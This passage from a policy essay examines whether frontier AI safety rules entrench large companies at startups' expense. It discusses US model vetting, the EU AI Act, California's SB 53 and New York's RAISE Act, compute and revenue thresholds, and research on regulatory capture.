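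Ball called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He thought the government's safety concerns were legitimate, but that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He also warned that developers earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so each week of delay is expensive. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models early, but a White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases.

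The direct targets were two of the largest AI developers, which doesn't look like regulatory capture by Anthropic or OpenAI and fits poorly with the theory that such companies benefit from licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that he thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

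Startups could still lose out if they aren't chosen as trusted partners. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes a discussion on 3 June at which Mehdi Jamei of the startup Veris AI said that companies like his should get new models before the public does. Another founder, Dmitri Mirakyan, complained of attempts to use regulation to create "a wider barrier of entry". They spoke the day after Trump signed the order and before the government had restricted any model, so they were describing harms they feared. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, sponsored the discussion.

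Later reports gave more reason for this fear. Officials finished the review framework in August but showed it only to selected companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that they had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. By September trusted-partner status was in great demand, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. That month, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Some of the signatories want stronger AI rules, so the concern is not limited to opponents of regulation. The plan did favour smaller developers in one way. It would exempt lower-cost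 open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

The restrictions on those models did not last. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, after a 12-day delay that is unlikely to have put many startups out of business. OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra, by early September. Anthropic's Fable is also back on public sale in a newer version, though it is unclear when the export controls ended or on what terms. The review process appears to remain in place. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

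On 29 September, six of the largest companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI), signed a separate, voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "They're going to be policing each other". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

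The accord imposes nothing on startups, but it states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If Congress codified the steps for every developer, startups would have to follow rules based on what six of the world's largest technology companies had found acceptable.

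## What supporters of safety rules reply

No supporter of frontier AI rules appears to have answered Hallas by name, which is unsurprising, since he has not publicly argued that such rules would protect OpenAI or Google. Supporters have answered others who make that argument, most often by saying that a law can exempt startups. In 2018, Hallas complained that tiered rules for social media would keep adding requirements as startups grew, and this complaint applies just as well to AI rules with size limits.

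### Rules for a handful of companies

Matt Clifford, who co-organised the Bletchley summit for the government, answered the accusation in 2023. He had announced that the only companies among about 100 attendees would be those building the most powerful models. According to Tech Monitor, he denied that this would let the technology giants "pull up the drawbridge", and said he knew about that risk and wanted the opposite. He argued that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, and that "companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate".

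Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that excluding prominent startups could leave decision-makers without critical input. Clifford's distinction doesn't really answer her concern. Even if a rule applies only to OpenAI, startups that build on OpenAI's models have an interest in its terms, and OpenAI has more influence over those terms if the startups are excluded from the discussions.

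Labour's manifesto promise to regulate a "handful of companies" takes the same approach as Clifford. It would cover only companies that develop the most powerful models, not those that build products on them. But the promise doesn't define how powerful a model has to be, and without a bill nobody can check whether a particular British company would be covered.

The EU has already had to decide which AI companies its safety rules cover. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) estimated that about ten companies worldwide build models that fall under the AI Act's safety and security requirements. "These are not garage startups", they wrote. They thought ordinary bureaucracy did European founders more harm. Launching a company takes ten minutes online in Estonia and costs about €200, while in Belgium the notary alone costs over €1,000 and the process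 can take weeks. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which supports AI safety rules, but Sten Tamkivi is a partner at Plural, a venture fund that invests in European startups. Startup investors therefore don't all oppose the rules, although a month after the article appeared, dozens of founders and investors asked the EU to pause the Act.

The figure of ten counts only the companies subject to the strictest duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU also requires technical documentation and a copyright policy for models trained with at least 10^23 operations. That is a hundredth of the computation that triggers the strictest duties. The number of companies could also grow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that "a handful of companies" develop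 the models with systemic risk, but that this may change.

### What an exemption saves

Two American states exempt smaller companies from their heaviest AI safety requirements based on revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies those requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold.

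In the earlier example, a safety rule cost a startup £500,000 a year. A $500 million exemption would remove that cost. The large company would still have to pay for compliance, and if it passed the whole cost on to customers, the startup's bill for AI models would rise by £1,000. Even then, the startup might also have to wait longer for a new model if the rule delayed its release.

Hallas's worry about growth is weaker when a rule applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. If complying cost £500,000, a startup that had just reached that threshold would spend little more than 0.1% of its revenue. It would still have to build its first compliance operation, but few companies of that size would find this impossible.

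A startup could come under the rules much sooner because of who owns it. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which it defines by control. If Google bought a small frontier developer, the developer would immediately exceed the revenue threshold. A minority investment presumably wouldn't have that effect, so many of the partnerships that Vinous Ali of Startup Coalition defends could continue without changing a startup's duties.

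A startup that trains a frontier model is only partly exempt. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, it must publish a short report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. This report is little more than a product description. The startup must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers. Only the larger developers have to publish a full safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

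SB 53 could also help startups directly. It provides for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to widen access to computing power. The first step is only a report to the legislature, due by January 2027, and the report depends on funding.

Supporters of safety rules should be a little uneasy about revenue exemptions. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a model as dangerous as OpenAI's and face only the lighter duties. This would favor newcomers rather than entrench incumbents, but the public would get less protection.

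### Compute thresholds

A revenue exemption decides which developers have the heaviest duties. The law must also decide which models count, and both the EU and California do so by training computation. The EU reserves its strictest duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That total includes work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

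The EU's threshold is flexible. Developers can contest the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 51*, the part of the AI Act that sets the threshold, also lets the Commission designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must update the threshold when technological progress requires it.

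California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's technology department, so changing the definitions would require new legislation.

As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is good for startups, but it is a strange result for a law about the most capable models, since Anthropic and Google build some of them.

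Anthropic has since shown how large the gap might be. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The figure includes training after a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

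One model above the 10^26 threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law. But the law requires developers to publish safety information before release only for models above the threshold, and it merely encourages them to report incidents involving other models. IT之家 paraphrased McCandlish as saying that reliance on the threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

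Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so an equally dangerous model can later fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a model needs 4 × 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous capability, and better methods halve that amount every year. After three years a developer could reach the same capability with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. After six years it would need about 6 × 10^24, which is below both.

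Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up, but better methods and cheaper chips help small companies too. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million. For modified versions of existing models, it paired 10^25 operations with $10 million. If those figures roughly match real training costs, a startup that had raised $50 million could afford to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51 has no revenue test, so the startup would have the same strict duties as Google unless it successfully contested the presumption. Compute thresholds are a less reliable way to spare startups than they seemed when only giants could afford to build very capable models.

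Combining a low compute threshold with a size test would avoid much of this problem. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic is an interested party, and it may be better prepared for the rules than some of its large competitors. But a rule that applies only to large developers is unlikely to keep startups out.

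A Michigan bill sets its threshold by spending instead of computation. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if its developer had spent over $100 million developing models in the previous 12 months. The bill appears to target DeepSeek's R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. It would cover a cheap model from a rich developer but exempt a startup that had spent $6 million in total. But it would also cover a well-funded challenger that the $500 million revenue test would exempt.

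### Duties on developers instead of their customers

Rules for large developers could also save startups work. Britain's existing regulators deal with AI mainly where people use it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for an additional regulator for the most powerful models. If the government wants models to resist "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, it can require this of the few companies that build them. Otherwise it has to ask thousands of businesses that use the models but lack both the expertise and the means to fix them.

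Suppose 1,000 startups build products on the same model, and each spends £5,000 testing whether users can jailbreak it. Together they spend £5 million on nearly identical tests, and none of them can repair the model. The developer could test the model once and fix the problems it found. Each startup would then have less to check, though it would still have to test its own product, since a model that is safe for general use could give bad medical advice.

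These savings aren't guaranteed. Ritchie wants rules for models in addition to rules for their use, so startups would save money only if existing regulators accepted the developers' tests and dropped overlapping requirements. A regulator nervous about AI could easily ask for the tests and keep its own requirements too.

Ritchie's proposal also includes mandatory testing before release and raises the possibility of blocking some models from being built. For startups that depend on the latest models, this brings back the risk of delays. Reynolds, the business secretary, fears that Britain could lose access altogether. Ritchie replies that a regulator "needn't automatically block our access" to models and would give Britain more bargaining power with AI companies. There is little evidence on which of them is right, because Britain has never tried to impose such a requirement.

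Ritchie has a better answer to the claim that a law would end free access. When Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, it chose which businesses could use it early, in discussion with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple. The British government had no formal say. A startup can therefore lose access to a model without any regulation, and it has nobody to appeal to if a developer chooses its larger competitors. Ritchie would give that decision to a regulator accountable to Parliament. Whether startups would do better under a regulator depends on how it chose, and the American government's selection of trusted partners is not an encouraging precedent.

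Officials also fear that developers would stop cooperating with the AI Security Institute if it might pass what it learned to a regulator. Ritchie takes this fear more seriously and proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. The institute already keeps developers' confidential information from existing regulators, including the CMA.

### Capture through weaker rules

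People who warn about regulatory capture in AI usually mean that large companies will ask for strict rules to keep competitors out. Many researchers worry more that the companies will get weak rules, or none. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They asked what the public should want from AI regulation, what companies wanted, and how companies tried to get it.

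Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to rules that were too weak, or to none. They named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Only three interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to affect competition. In one, an economist said that building regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

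The study is better evidence of what experts feared than of what companies were doing. Most of the experts were in the United States, and the researchers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. One expert thought developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products, but that no longer seems true of OpenAI or Anthropic.

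A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues an explanation closer to the startup objection. Large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to meet the same standard. But a European think tank executive described industry attempts to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. That would hurt startups, many of which deploy these models. So Allied for Startups may have worked against the interests of some of its own members in 2023 when it opposed putting duties on general-purpose models.

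Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 tactics, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them. The most common justification for these tactics was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, at 15%. One tactic is large companies recruiting small businesses to oppose a policy, although there's no evidence that this explains any of Startup Coalition's positions.

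These numbers don't measure how much capture there is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. They drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection chosen for its relevance to capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters. Two researchers labelled each article, and before discussing their answers they had identified exactly the same tactics in just 21 of the 100. The labels also don't show whether someone who said that regulation stifles innovation was protecting a large company or sincerely believed it.

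Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against California's SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. The large developers' lobby, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded many changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Medium-sized developers gained most from the higher threshold, but the largest benefited from the other two changes.

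Similarly, New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". A later amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But Illinois kept its audit requirement, so the industry doesn't always get what it wants.

Challengers also lobby for weaker rules. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up Mistral, a French AI startup. Cédric O, a former French minister who had been known as a critic of the technology industry, became involved with the company and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Mistral could reasonably say that it needed relief to compete with OpenAI, but it was also a developer of powerful models trying to escape safety duties.

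These cases make it harder to believe that large AI companies generally want strict rules as protection from startups. They don't show that strict rules would be harmless to startups, because a company can oppose a law that would end up helping it. The companies also disagree with each other and change their positions. Anthropic supported SB 53 while much of the industry opposed it, and in 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models.
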